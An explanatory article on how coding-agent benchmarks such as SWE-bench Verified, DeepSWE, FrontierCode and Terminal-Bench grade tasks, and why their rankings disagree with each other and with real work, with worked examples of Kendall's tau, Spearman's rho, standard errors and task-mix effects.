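# Do coding-benchmark rankings match performance on real work, and why do they disagree with each other?

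## What a coding benchmark ranks and what counts as real work

A coding benchmark, or suite, is a fixed set of programming tasks with a rule for grading attempts. Researchers and companies run AI coding agents on the same tasks and publish a leaderboard that ranks them by how often they succeed. An agent is a language model, such as Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra, running in a harness. The harness, such as Claude Code or Codex, is the software that lets the model read files, edit code and run commands. Each leaderboard row therefore describes a model and harness together, even if it lists only the model's name. The result is usually for one level of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before and between actions.

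Coding-benchmark tasks have changed a good deal in five years. HumanEval, which OpenAI published in 2021, consisted of short, self-contained Python problems. Satish Chandra, a software engineer at Google, writes in *Benchmarks for AI in Software Engineering*, published in Communications of the ACM, that these problems resembled puzzles and had little to do with an engineer's daily work. SWE-bench, which a Princeton-led group released in 2023, took real bug reports from GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code, and required a working fix inside the project's full code base. Most benchmarks now in use follow that pattern.

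### One task from start to finish

In an invented example, a small Python library turns durations such as "1h30m" into seconds, and a user reports that "1h 30m", with a space, crashes it. The benchmark's builders save the repository at its base commit, the version of the code just before the bug was fixed, and put it in a container, an isolated environment with everything the project needs to run. They give the agent the container and tell it in a prompt that durations with spaces crash the parser and that "1h 30m" should give the same result as "1h30m".

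The agent searches the repository, finds the parsing function and adds a line that deletes a space before parsing begins. It runs the project's existing tests, which pass, and commits its work. That one line is its patch, the set of code changes it submits.

*DeepSWE*, a benchmark from the data company Datacurve, stores each task as a folder containing the prompt, instructions for building the container, a reference solution and tests that the agent never sees. When the agent finishes, a script extracts its commits as a patch, applies the patch to the code in a clean container and runs the tests there, so nothing else the agent did in its own container affects the result.

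Suppose the hidden tests for the duration library include one for "1h 30m", one for "1d 2h 30m", and the forty tests the project already had. The agent's new line deletes only the first space, so "1d 2h 30m" still crashes. One test of the forty-two fails, and the whole attempt counts as a failure. SWE-bench and the benchmarks derived from it apply the same all-or-nothing rule. An attempt succeeds only if the tests that failed before the change now pass and those that passed before still pass.

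The reference patch, usually a human's fix, does not affect the grade. Datacurve keeps it only so that reviewers can check the task, and any other patch that passes the tests counts equally. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan, 2026) cautions that "resolved", the usual word for success, means only that the benchmark accepted the attempt. It does not establish that the project's maintainers would accept the patch or that the tests covered everything relevant.

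The same agent can pass a task once and fail it the next time, so a ranking based on a single run is unreliable. According to the research institute Epoch AI, each agent on the DeepSWE leaderboard attempts all 113 tasks four times. The leaderboard ranks agents by pass rate, the share of scored attempts that the grader accepts.

### Six suites and their makers

SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in 2024 with the creators of the original SWE-bench, contains 500 GitHub issues from 12 open-source Python projects. Human reviewers screened the issues for clear descriptions and reliable tests. Hidden tests determine whether a model has resolved each issue. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the suite flawed, and OpenAI has stopped using it.

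Scale AI, a company that sells training data and evaluations, built SWE-bench Pro as a harder successor. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories. Of these tasks, 731 are public, 858 are held back and 276 come from the private code of start-ups. The average solution changes about 107 lines across four files, and some tasks may take a professional hours or days, according to Deng and Da's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025). Hidden tests again decide whether a solution passes, but an audit in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

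Datacurve wrote DeepSWE's 113 tasks from scratch rather than drawing on old bug reports. The tasks cover 91 open-source repositories in five languages. Datacurve never submitted the solutions to those projects, so a model is less likely to have seen them in training. The hidden tests check what the program does, regardless of how the agent arranged the code or named its functions.

FrontierCode sets a stricter standard by testing whether a patch is mergeable, meaning good enough for the project's maintainer to accept. Its developer, Cognition, sells the coding agent Devin and trains its own models. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 open-source maintainers spent over 40 hours on each task. They wrote a rubric for each one, a weighted checklist covering correctness, the agent's own tests, style and how much of the code base the patch touches.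 Automated tests settle some items and a language model judges others. A patch that fails any item marked as a "blocker" scores zero. In October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) replaced version 1.1's main set of 100 tasks with larger tasks from 55% more repositories.

Terminal-Bench is a community project hosted by the Laude Institute and Harbor, a framework for running such tests. Its tasks are done at a computer's command line, and many of them are not software maintenance. Terminal-Bench 3.0 had 74 tasks in seven domains, and agents submitted database snapshots, mathematical proofs, CAD files and music scores, which were then checked in a separate container. For version 4.0, the team removed eight tasks, repaired 19 and gave every task an eight-hour limit. The team considers such changes a reason to rerun every agent, so scores on 3.0 and 4.0 should not be compared directly.

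CursorBench is the in-house suite of Cursor, which sells a code editor with a built-in agent. Cursor draws the tasks from real sessions in its editor and scores each agent on correctness. The tasks include bug finding, planning and code review as well as editing, and the prompts can be very bare. One is just a pasted error trace and the word "fix", according to *Working at the frontier*, a customer story by Anthropic, whose models Cursor ranks. The agents run exactly as they would in Cursor's product, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), so Cursor's customers use the same harness.

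### Four outcomes that can stand for real work

A team's real workload is the mix of coding tasks it gives its agents, weighted by how often each kind arises. Anyone checking whether a ranking matches performance on that workload first has to decide what counts as success. There are four plausible measures, each of which gives stronger evidence than the one before it and usually takes longer to collect.

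The weakest standard for real work is that the team's own tests pass. Checking this takes minutes and little effort, but it misses the same problems as a benchmark's hidden tests. An agent working on the duration library could leave the old parser alone and write a second one for durations with spaces. All forty-two tests would pass, but the project would have two parsers to maintain.

Acceptance in review is more informative than passing tests, because a reviewer would probably object to some flaws that tests miss. Lu and colleagues give an example from a C++ project, where the task was to create one function for printing warnings and use it everywhere. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 called the new function for the first line and then wrote the remaining lines straight to the error output. The program behaves identically either way, but the patch fails a blocking requirement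 because those remaining lines would still go to the error output if someone later changed where warnings are sent. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), a study by the independent evaluation group METR, found that maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Acceptance is also an imperfect measure, because reviewers miss bugs and disagree with one another. A count of accepted patches also doesn't show which ones a reviewer sent back three times or half rewrote.

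Survival in the codebase is harder to fake. If after some months nobody has reverted or repaired a patch, and no bug report has been traced to it, the patch was probably sound. But code can also survive because nobody runs it. Survival also doesn't measure how much human attention the patch took, and by the time the result is known, the team may well have moved to a newer model.

Developer time saved is the measure closest to what a company pays for, because it can include the hours spent writing prompts, reviewing and cleaning up as well as the hours of typing avoided. It is also the hardest to establish, because someone has to know how long the same work would have taken without the agent. The saving depends on the people and the tasks as much as on the tool, so it is hard to credit one agent over another. The measure can also miss extra work that arises later, when somebody has to change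 the code. Shayanfar and colleagues, whose study relies on benchmark tests, say that productivity and review costs need separate measurement.

According to Chandra, the experience of real users is the ultimate measure, but it comes late and at some inconvenience to those users. Most companies therefore invest in benchmarks they can run beforehand, including when they choose between models.

### Level and rank

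A benchmark can match real work in level or in rank, and it can do one without the other. It matches in level if its scores predict success rates on real work. METR, for example, asks whether a model that scores 60% on SWE-bench Verified can resolve 60% of real issues. A benchmark matches in rank if an agent that beats another on the benchmark also beats it on the real workload.

Two invented agents, Heron and Finch, illustrate how rankings can differ. Each has a published benchmark score, and two teams have tried both agents on their own tasks.

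| Agent | Benchmark | Web team's tasks | Embedded-software team's tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron | 70% | 35% | 66% |
| Finch | 64% | 28% | 69% |

For the web team, both agents succeed about half as often as the benchmark suggests, or less. The benchmark still ranks them correctly, so a team that bought Heron because of the leaderboard bought the better agent. For the embedded-software team, the ranking is reversed, even though each agent's benchmark score is within five points of its actual success rate.

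The two errors also have different consequences. The web team chose the right agent, but it will be in trouble if it planned its quarter around an agent that finishes seven tasks in ten. The embedded-software team planned well, and choosing the worse agent loses it three tasks in every hundred. Agents with nearly equal scores can easily swap ranks, and the swap often matters little. Cursor warns under its own leaderboard that small differences may not be statistically meaningful.

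Scores can also differ widely between two benchmarks while the leading models stay the same. When Scale AI introduced SWE-bench Pro, most top models were scoring above 70% on SWE-bench Verified. The same four models led on the new benchmark, but the best two, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored only 23.3% and 23.1%. Scores also go out of date quickly. Eight months later, according to OpenAI, the best pass rate on the public part of SWE-bench Pro was 80.3%.

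FrontierCode's update from version 1.1 to 2.0 left the top two models in place but moved SWE-2, Cognition's own model, from third to sixth. Cognition published scores for eight models on both versions, and all eight scored lower on 2.0. Claude Opus 5.5 went from 54.6% to 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra from 53.3% to 42.8%. SWE-2 fell from 50.0% to 23.9%, which widened its gap to the leader from under five points to more than twenty. Someone who had considered SWE-2 a nearly equal alternative to the top two would have had to think again.

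FrontierCode's headline number is also a poor guide to a model's absolute level of performance because it is an average rubric score, not a pass rate. A patch that clears every blocker earns a weighted share of the rubric, often less than full marks, and any other patch earns nothing. The average score therefore cannot exceed the share of attempts that pass, and will usually be lower. A score of 45.5% means that at least 45.5% of attempts cleared the blockers.

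A company choosing a coding tool mostly needs to know the tools' rank and price. To decide how many tasks to hand over and how many reviewers to keep, it also needs to know how well the tool performs in absolute terms.

Developers making safety decisions need to know a model's level of ability rather than its rank, because they are judging whether it can do a certain thing at all. OpenAI says that accurate measurement of its models' capabilities matters for decisions under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for handling models that could cause severe harm, and that flawed evaluations can misrepresent the case for a model's safety. A score that is too low is the more dangerous error for a safety team, whereas a buyer loses money when a score is too high. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro found flaws that can move scores either way, since some tests reject correct patches and others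 accept incomplete ones.

When laboratories announce a model, they mainly want to show how it ranks. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) opens by reporting that SWE-2 scored within one point of Claude Fable 5.1 on FrontierCode 1.1 at a 64% lower cost. It then compares seven models on four coding benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra ranks first on three of them, and SWE-2 ranks first on the fourth, Terminal-Bench 2.1.

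## Measuring how far two leaderboards agree

Cognition's SWE-2 announcement of September 2026 compared seven models on four suites. Their scores are below, in per cent, with each model's rank on the suite in brackets.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 Main | DeepSWE 1.1 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal-Bench 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3 (1) | 74.1 (1) | 89.9 (3) | 57.9 (1) |
| Fable 5.1 | 50.9 (2) | 67.4 (6) | 91.4 (2) | 55.8 (2) |
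| SWE-2 | 50.0 (3) | 73.0 (2) | 92.8 (1) | 27.3 (4) |
| Grok 4.6 | 48.0 (4) | 67.5 (5) | 88.4 (5) | 20.3 (6) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47.5 (5) | 72.7 (3) | 88.8 (4) | 37.3 (3) |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2 (6) | 68.5 (4) | 88.3 (6) | 21.5 (5) |
| SWE-1.7 | 42.0 (7) | 37.7 (7) | 81.5 (7) | 7.6 (7) |

SWE-1.7 comes last on all four suites. Fable 5.1 comes second on three and sixth on DeepSWE, so a company that consulted only DeepSWE would probably have ruled it out. Two standard statistics measure how closely such rankings agree.

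### Reversed pairs and Kendall's tau

Seven models form 7 × 6 / 2 = 21 pairs. For each pair, either both suites put the same model ahead or the pair is a rank reversal. Kendall's tau is the number of agreeing pairs C minus the number of reversed pairs D, divided by the number of all pairs among n models:

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Tau is 1 when the two orders are identical and −1 when they are exactly opposite. The share of reversed pairs is (1 − τ)/2 (*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, 2026), so a tau of 0 means half the pairs are reversed.

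You can count reversals by hand by listing the models' DeepSWE ranks in FrontierCode order, which gives 1, 6, 2, 5, 3, 4, 7. A pair is reversed when the larger number comes first. The 6 comes before 2, 5, 3 and 4, which makes four reversals, and the 5 comes before 3 and 4, which makes two more. So D is 6, C is 15, and tau is 9/21, or 0.43.

Four of the six reversed pairs include Fable 5.1. Without it, two of the remaining 15 pairs are reversed, and tau rises to 0.73.

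FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench 4 agree better. Listed in FrontierCode order, the seven models rank 1, 2, 4, 6, 3, 5 and 7 on Terminal-Bench 4. Three of the 21 pairs are reversed: on Terminal-Bench 4, GPT-5.6 Sol ranks above SWE-2 and Grok 4.6, and Kimi K3 ranks above Grok 4.6. The other 18 pairs agree, so tau is (18 − 3)/21, or 0.71.

With only seven models, a tau of 0.43 is weak evidence that two suites measure the same thing. Seven models can be ranked in 5,040 ways, and 602 of those rankings have six or fewer reversals against any given order. A random ranking would therefore agree at least this well with FrontierCode about one time in eight. Only 76 of the rankings, or 1.5%, have three or fewer reversals, so the agreement with Terminal-Bench 4 is much harder to attribute to chance.

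### Spearman's rank correlation

Spearman's coefficient uses the distance each model moves between the two rankings. If d is a model's rank on one suite minus its rank on the other, and no two models tie, then

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Between FrontierCode and DeepSWE, the seven models, in table order, move by 0, 4, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 0 places. The squares of these moves add up to 26, so Spearman's ρ = 1 − 156/336 = 0.54. Fable 5.1's move of four places contributes 16 of the 26. Squaring makes ρ sensitive to a large move by one model, whereas tau gives every reversed pair the same weight. Between FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench 4, the squares add up to 10, and ρ is 0.82.

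Spearman's rho is usually further from zero than Kendall's tau on the same data, so a rho from one paper can't be compared with a tau from another. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the hidden tests in SWE-bench Verified and reports a Spearman coefficient of 0.79 between the rankings of 30 agents before and after the change. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) reports 0.45 between the rankings of eight submissions on GSO and SWE-fficiency, two suites about making code faster. The suites put nine of the 28 pairs of submissions in opposite order.

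Neither statistic accounts for the size of the gaps between scores. Grok 4.6 trails Fable 5.1 on FrontierCode but leads it by 0.1 points on DeepSWE, and that counts as a full reversal. In five of the six pairs that reverse between the two suites, the models are within 1.1 points of each other on at least one suite. The exception is Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Fable leads by 3.4 points on FrontierCode and trails by 5.3 on DeepSWE, so any evidence of a real disagreement comes mostly from that pair.

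### Versions of one suite

The two versions of Terminal-Bench in Cognition's table order five of the 21 pairs of models differently, more than Terminal-Bench 4 and FrontierCode do. SWE-2 is first on version 2.1 and fourth on version 4. The top six models on version 2.1 all scored between 88.3% and 92.8%, but the same six range from 20.3% to 57.9% on version 4.

FrontierCode's order also changed between versions 1.1 and 2.0, as Cognition's full list of scores shows.

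| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6 (1) | 45.5 (1) | −9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3 (2) | 42.8 (2) | −10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0 (3) | 23.9 (6) | −26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6 (4) | 28.6 (3) | −19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5 (5) | 26.3 (4) | −21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0 (6) | 24.3 (5) | −22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2 (7) | 17.7 (8) | −26.5 |
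| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9 (8) | 19.3 (7) | −24.6 |

Despite SWE-2's fall, only four of the 28 pairs are reversed, three of them involving SWE-2, and tau is 0.71. Tau can be fairly high even when the model a buyer is considering ranks very differently on the two leaderboards.

The score of Kimi K3, the model from which Cognition trained SWE-2, fell by almost the same amount. SWE-2 led it by 5.8 points on version 1.1 and leads it by 6.2 on version 2.0. The gains from Cognition's training therefore seem to have carried over, and both models have trouble with the larger tasks. According to Cognition, the reference solutions in 2.0 change 67% more files and 89% more lines than those in 1.1, and the tasks have 43% more blocking criteria.

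By contrast, Datacurve kept its tasks when it revised DeepSWE. It changed how agents run and how their code reaches the grader, and removed some unreliable tests. *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) reports that pass rates and model rankings stayed close to the first version's. This is only one case, with eight models, but it is consistent with the idea that new tasks change rankings more than a cleaner rerun of the old tasks does.

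The FrontierCode 2.0 ranking already includes later models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports scores of 49.1% for the new model, which puts it ahead of Opus 5.5, 41.1% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 32.4% for the older Fable 5.1. SWE-2 scores nearly the same as Fable 5.1 on version 1.1 but 8.5 points below it on version 2.0.

Anthropic's table also scores the same five models on a second coding suite, FrontierSWE v2, and nine of the ten pairs of models are in the same order on both suites. The exception is GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5, with Astra ahead on FrontierSWE v2 by 65.5% to 62.3%.

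### A suite where the order moved within two months

Two models can also change order on a suite whose tasks stay the same. In *FrontierCS 2*, Mang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) took the code released with published computer-science papers, deleted the part that implemented each paper's contribution, and asked agents to write something better. An agent has five hours and can submit patches during that time for a provisional score. It passes only if its final patch beats the original code on every metric and every held-out workload. There are 48 tasks, from database queries to circuits for network cards. Twelve agents tried each task once, and Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 58%.

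That October paper's capability index ranks GPT-6 Astra above Gemini 4 Argon. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December the public leaderboard had grown to 20 models, and Argon had 26 passes to Astra's 22. In October every agent except Opus 5.5 had passed fewer than half its tasks, so Argon had at most 23 passes. Argon's provider had refused two of its runs, which Mang and colleagues counted as failures. If both runs had later passed, Argon would have had at most 25 passes, so at least one other result must have changed.

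The same two models also switch order between DeepSWE 1.1 and FrontierCode 2.0. Argon scores 77.9% on DeepSWE (Cross, 2026, *Google's 77.9% Agent Win vs. NVIDIA's Safety Push*), against Astra's 74.1%, but Astra leads on FrontierCode by 42.8% to 26.3%. That 16.5-point gap and a gap of four tasks out of 48 on another suite are very different amounts of evidence, and comparing them requires knowing how much a score can vary by chance.

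### How much a score can move by chance

The 100 tasks in FrontierCode 1.1 Main are a sample of the tasks its maintainers could have written. Each model would have scored somewhat higher or lower on another hundred of the same kind, and the standard error is the typical size of that difference.

Suppose a model has probability p of passing a task drawn at random. The result is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and its variance is p(1 − p). If the tasks are independent, the average over N of them has variance p(1 − p)/N, and the standard error is the square root of that:

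SE = √(p(1 − p)/N)

The product p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5, where it is 0.25. For 100 tasks, the standard error is then √0.0025, or 5 percentage points. FrontierCode awards partial marks, but scores between 0 and 1 cannot vary more than pass-or-fail results with the same average, so its standard error for 100 tasks is also at most 5 points. At Astra's score on DeepSWE's 113 tasks, the formula gives 4.1 points. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* lists 34 tasks, for which the formula gives about 8 points, more than twice Astra's lead over Opus 5.5.

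Running the same tasks again removes only part of this error. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two sources of noise. One is the variation in a model's results from run to run. The other is the choice of tasks, some of which suit a given model better than others. With K runs of each task,

variance of the score = (task variance + run variance / K) / N

Suppose an agent always passes 30 of 100 tasks, always fails another 30, and passes each of the remaining 40 half the time. Its task variance is 0.15 and its run variance is 0.10. The standard error is 5.0 points after one run of every task and 4.1 after five runs. Even endless runs would only reduce it to 3.9, because they would give the agent's exact average on these 100 tasks but leave its average on another 100 uncertain.

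Wang gives an even simpler example, in which two models answer 100 true-or-false questions and get 50 and 52 right. Each model gives the same answers on every run, so there is no run-to-run noise. The number of right answers still has a standard deviation of 5 across possible sets of questions, so a difference of two is unremarkable.

A large number of runs can therefore make a score look more precise than it is. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) reports 640 scored runs, from eight configurations attempting ten tasks eight times each. The standard error on the leader's 38.8% could be as high as 15 points if the agent passes some tasks nearly every time and fails the rest nearly every time. By contrast, Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* reports that each score on that benchmark is the mean of five runs over 100 tasks.

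Task noise matters to a company choosing a coding agent, because none of the company's own work is on the benchmark. It would not matter to someone who cared only about the benchmark's particular tasks. Wang's example of such a case is a driving-theory test whose questions are published in advance. Run-to-run confidence intervals, such as those Epoch AI records from the DeepSWE leaderboard, are too narrow for the company's purpose because they leave out task noise. Wang criticises the Terminal-Bench paper for measuring noise this way. Most leaderboards print no margin of error, but Terminal-Bench does. On version 2.1, its top two entries scored 83.4% ± 2.2 and 83.1% ± 2.0.

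### Comparing two agents task by task

GPT-6 Astra leads Fable 5.1 by 2.4 points on FrontierCode 1.1. If the two models had been tested on different sets of 100 tasks, the 5-point standard errors of their scores would combine to √(5² + 5²), or 7.1 points. The lead would be about a third of that. By convention, a difference has to be about twice its standard error before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so Astra would have needed a lead of about 14 points.

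But they took the same tasks, and a hard task tends to be hard for both. When the results rise and fall together, part of the error cancels in the difference:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The top two entries on SWE-bench Verified show how much this can help. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected the published task-by-task results of 134 submissions to it. The two leaders each solve 396 of the 500 tasks. Both solve 378, neither solves 86, and each solves 18 that the other misses. The 464 tasks on which they had the same result provide no evidence about which agent is better, and the uncertainty comes from the other 36. The standard error of the difference is √36/500, or 1.2 points. Treating the two scores as independent would have given 2.6 points.

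The usual test for pass-or-fail results is McNemar's. It ignores the tasks that both agents pass or both fail, and checks whether the rest split between the two agents more unevenly than chance would plausibly explain. Scores with partial marks, such as FrontierCode's, usually call for a paired t-test on the differences between the two agents' scores on each task. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) explains which test suits each kind of score, and warns that choosing which pair of agents to test after seeing the results biases the comparison.

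Cognition's table gives only total scores for Astra and Fable 5.1, but we can roughly estimate the standard error of the difference between them. Wang found that for many suites, including SWE-bench Verified, the variance of the paired difference is about as large as the variance of one model's score. For 100 tasks with one run each, that means a standard error of about 5 points. If the two models were as alike as the two leaders on SWE-bench Verified, it would be about 3.3 points. Averaging five runs reduces it further, to 1.5 points at best, if random variation between runs were the only source of noise. Astra's lead is therefore between about 0.5 and 1.6 standard errors, so even under the most favorable assumptions, FrontierCode 1.1 alone is not enough to tell which model is better.

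On other suites, Astra leads Fable 5.1 by 6.7 points on DeepSWE, 10.4 on FrontierCode 2.0 and 9.2 on FrontierSWE v2. Fable leads by 1.5 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and by 2.4 on LibraryDesignBench, which tests how well models design code libraries for other agents to use. Snorkel AI's *Benchmarks for what frontier AI hasn't solved* lists the LibraryDesignBench scores as 47.5% for Fable and 45.1% for Astra. The large gaps all favour Astra, while the small ones are split between the two models. This pattern is a fair reason to think Astra is the stronger model on public suites, and a much better reason than the original 2.4-point gap.

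Argon passed four more tasks than Astra on FrontierCS 2, a gap that cannot be statistically significant whichever tasks each agent passed. The strongest evidence for Argon would be if it passed all 22 of Astra's tasks and four more. Even then, if the two agents were equally good, all four of the tasks on which they differed would go to the same agent one time in eight, well above the usual threshold of one in twenty. Mang and colleagues also say that the intervals on their index separate only agents that are far apart.

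The one substantial reversal between FrontierCode and DeepSWE, Fable 5.1 against GPT-5.6 Sol, is less clear. The gap between the two models changes by 8.7 points from one suite to the other. By Wang's rule, the standard error of that change would be about 6.6 points with one run per task, and the repeated runs reduce it by an unknown amount. The change may well be real, but this pair was chosen after the fact as the most striking of 21, so chance may account for some of it.

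Reversals are also common when neither suite is flawed. Suppose one agent is truly 2.4 points better than another, and two teams each draw 100 fresh tasks from the same source and run each task once. If the measured gap has a standard error of 5 points, each team has about a 68% chance of ranking the pair correctly, and the two leaderboards contradict each other 43% of the time. For a true gap of 10 points, that falls to about 4%. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark paper about tabular data, proves that when two equally large benchmarks rank many models, their expected disagreement shrinks exponentially as both benchmarks grow. The rate is determined by the pair of models that is hardest to tell apart.

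### Machines and time limits

The standard errors so far assume that every agent worked under the same conditions. An agent has to install packages, compile code and run tests inside its container. If the container runs out of memory, the attempt can fail even when the model made no mistake.

*Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals*, a study from Anthropic, measured how computing resources affect scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Scores differed by 6 percentage points between the setups with the most and the least resources, which is more than chance would explain and more than twice Astra's lead over Fable 5.1. The study used six configurations, according to ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026). Up to about three times the specified resources, the extra capacity mostly prevented spurious crashes, which a careful operator can eliminate. Beyond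 that, it helped agents solve tasks they otherwise could not, which changes what the benchmark measures. One summary of the study, *Infrastructure configuration affects agentic coding evals as much as model capability*, advises scepticism about gaps below 3 points unless the setup is documented.

If every agent's score rises or falls by the same amount, the ranking stays the same. The ranking can change when two scores come from different laboratories' machines, or when one agent needs more resources than another. Terminal-Bench's maintainers noticed that Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes ran into time limits. It used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, against 6.5 billion for Opus 5. A short limit puts a model that uses so many tokens at a disadvantage. For version 4.0, the maintainers first ran the tasks with ample resources, then chose settings that no longer affected the scores, including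 the eight-hour limit. Frontier models now rarely or never time out.

DeepSWE counts a timeout as a failure, but Epoch AI notes that its scoring leaves out errors by the model's provider or the infrastructure. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, allowed 100 minutes per task when it ran SWE-bench Pro, with eight processors and 16 gigabytes of memory. Because those details are published, another team can at least repeat the conditions before comparing its own scores.

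### Why suites agree on the whole field and disagree at the top

The examples so far, which make the leaderboards look rather unreliable, all involve strong models. Over a wider range of ability, a single number per agent predicts a great deal.

Liu and colleagues tested this on SWE-bench Verified, using 134 submissions that each solve between 2 and 396 tasks. They fitted an item response model, a method from educational testing that gives each agent a single ability score and each task a difficulty and a measure of how sharply it separates strong agents from weak ones. The model reproduced 87% of the individual passes and failures, compared with 55% for always guessing the more common outcome. So one common factor accounts for much of the variation in which agents solve which tasks, at least within this benchmark.

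Epoch AI applies the same idea across suites in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The index data lists GPT-5 nano at 140.9 and GPT-5.4 mini at 149.0, with what appear to be uncertainty intervals of 136.0 to 146.0 and 145.8 to 155.0. These intervals overlap slightly, so the index barely separates the two small models.

Mang and colleagues adapted the index for FrontierCS 2. In their version, an agent of strength θ beats the original code on a metric of difficulty β with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ − β)), before an adjustment for how well the particular run went. An extra ten points of strength multiplies the odds by 2.72, which would raise a 50% chance to 73%. The adjustment for individual runs was large, with a standard deviation of about 20 points. Each agent tried each task only once, so that figure mixes luck with any special aptitude an agent has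 for a task. Either way, an agent's overall strength leaves much of its performance on individual tasks unexplained.

A general factor can be strong even when the order of the top agents is close to arbitrary, because of what statisticians call restriction of range. The example below uses eight invented agents. Each benchmark score differs from the agent's true ability by at most three points because of quirks of the benchmark.

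| Agent | True ability | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 72 | 67 |
| B | 69 | 68 | 71 |
| C | 68 | 69 | 66 |
| D | 67 | 66 | 69 |
| E | 55 | 54 | 57 |
| F | 40 | 42 | 38 |
| G | 25 | 24 | 26 |
| H | 10 | 11 | 9 |

Across all eight agents, four of the 28 pairs are reversed and tau is 0.71. All four reversals are among A, B, C and D, which form only six pairs, so tau for those agents is −0.33 and the benchmarks disagree more often than they agree. The quirks are no larger at the top of the table than at the bottom, but the scores there are closer together, so a three-point quirk can easily move D past A but cannot move G past F, which is 15 points better.

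The same is true of Cognition's seven models. SWE-1.7 is last on both FrontierCode and DeepSWE, which accounts for six of the 15 agreeing pairs. Without it, six of the remaining 15 pairs are reversed and tau drops from 0.43 to 0.20. Adding a few old models to a comparison can therefore make two suites look more consistent.

Liu and colleagues measured internal consistency among real agents with a coefficient that approaches 1 when the tasks in a suite all tend to favour the same agents. It is 0.994 for all 134 submissions to SWE-bench Verified, but falls to 0.722 for the top twenty and 0.475 for the top ten. The tasks are the same each time, but the top ten agents all solve the same 285 and all fail the same 51, so only the remaining 164 distinguish between them.

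They then ran McNemar's test on each neighbouring pair in the top thirty, whose scores span only 8.8 points. None of the 29 pairs differed significantly. In a typical pair, one agent solved one more task than the other, and their results differed on 61 tasks. One agent would need to solve at least 39 of those 61, a lead of 17 tasks or 3.4 points, for the difference to be significant at the usual level. On the original SWE-bench test set, which has 2,294 tasks and scores from 0.2% to 52.6%, 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs differed significantly. On SWE-bench Lite, which has only 299 tasks, no neighbouring pair in the top thirty did, even though their scores span 21 points.

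Readers can still learn something from a crowded leaderboard by comparing entries that are further apart. Of the 435 pairs of agents in the Verified top thirty, 194 differ significantly when each pair is tested alone, and 41 still do after a strict correction for running so many tests. Liu and colleagues used the uncorrected results to sort the thirty agents into three tiers, of eight, twelve and ten. The corrected results give only two tiers, of nineteen and eleven.

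## Comparing the work that the tasks contain

Larger samples of tasks would remove ranking reversals caused by chance. But two suites with thousands of tasks each could still rank the same agents differently, because agents have different strengths and suites contain different kinds of work.

### How the mix of tasks changes the order

Suppose an invented agent, Plover, fixes 80% of the bugs it is given and completes 40% of the new features. Another, Wren, fixes 70% of the bugs and completes 55% of the features. Suppose also that one suite is mostly bug fixes and the other mostly features.

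| Agent | Bug fixes | New features | Suite with 80% bug fixes | Suite with 20% bug fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plover | 80% | 40% | 72% | 48% |
| Wren | 70% | 55% | 67% | 58% |

Plover wins on one suite and Wren on the other, although neither agent changed and both suites graded every attempt correctly. If w is the share of bug fixes, Plover scores 80w + 40(1 − w) and Wren scores 70w + 55(1 − w). The scores are equal at w = 0.6, so Plover leads when more than 60% of the tasks are bug fixes and Wren leads when fewer are. A team can do the same calculation for its own mix of tasks if a benchmark publishes a score for each type.

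If one agent is better at both kinds of work, it ranks higher whatever the mix, and the strongest agent is often better at both. *SWE-Compass* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 2,000 tasks of eight types, including bug fixing, test writing, code explanation and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). In the SWE-agent harness, Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest on every type except new features, where Qwen3-Coder-480B led it by 17.9% to 16.5%. That lead is three or four tasks if the eight types are about equally common. It disappeared when the same two models ran in Claude Code.

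Models further down the table differ more. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 22.4% across the eight types and Qwen3-Coder-30B averaged 20.7%. Gemini scored higher on explaining code (51.8% to 38.4%), but Qwen scored higher on refactoring (23.6% to 14.9%). A team that used the average to choose an agent for refactoring would have picked the one that was worse at it.

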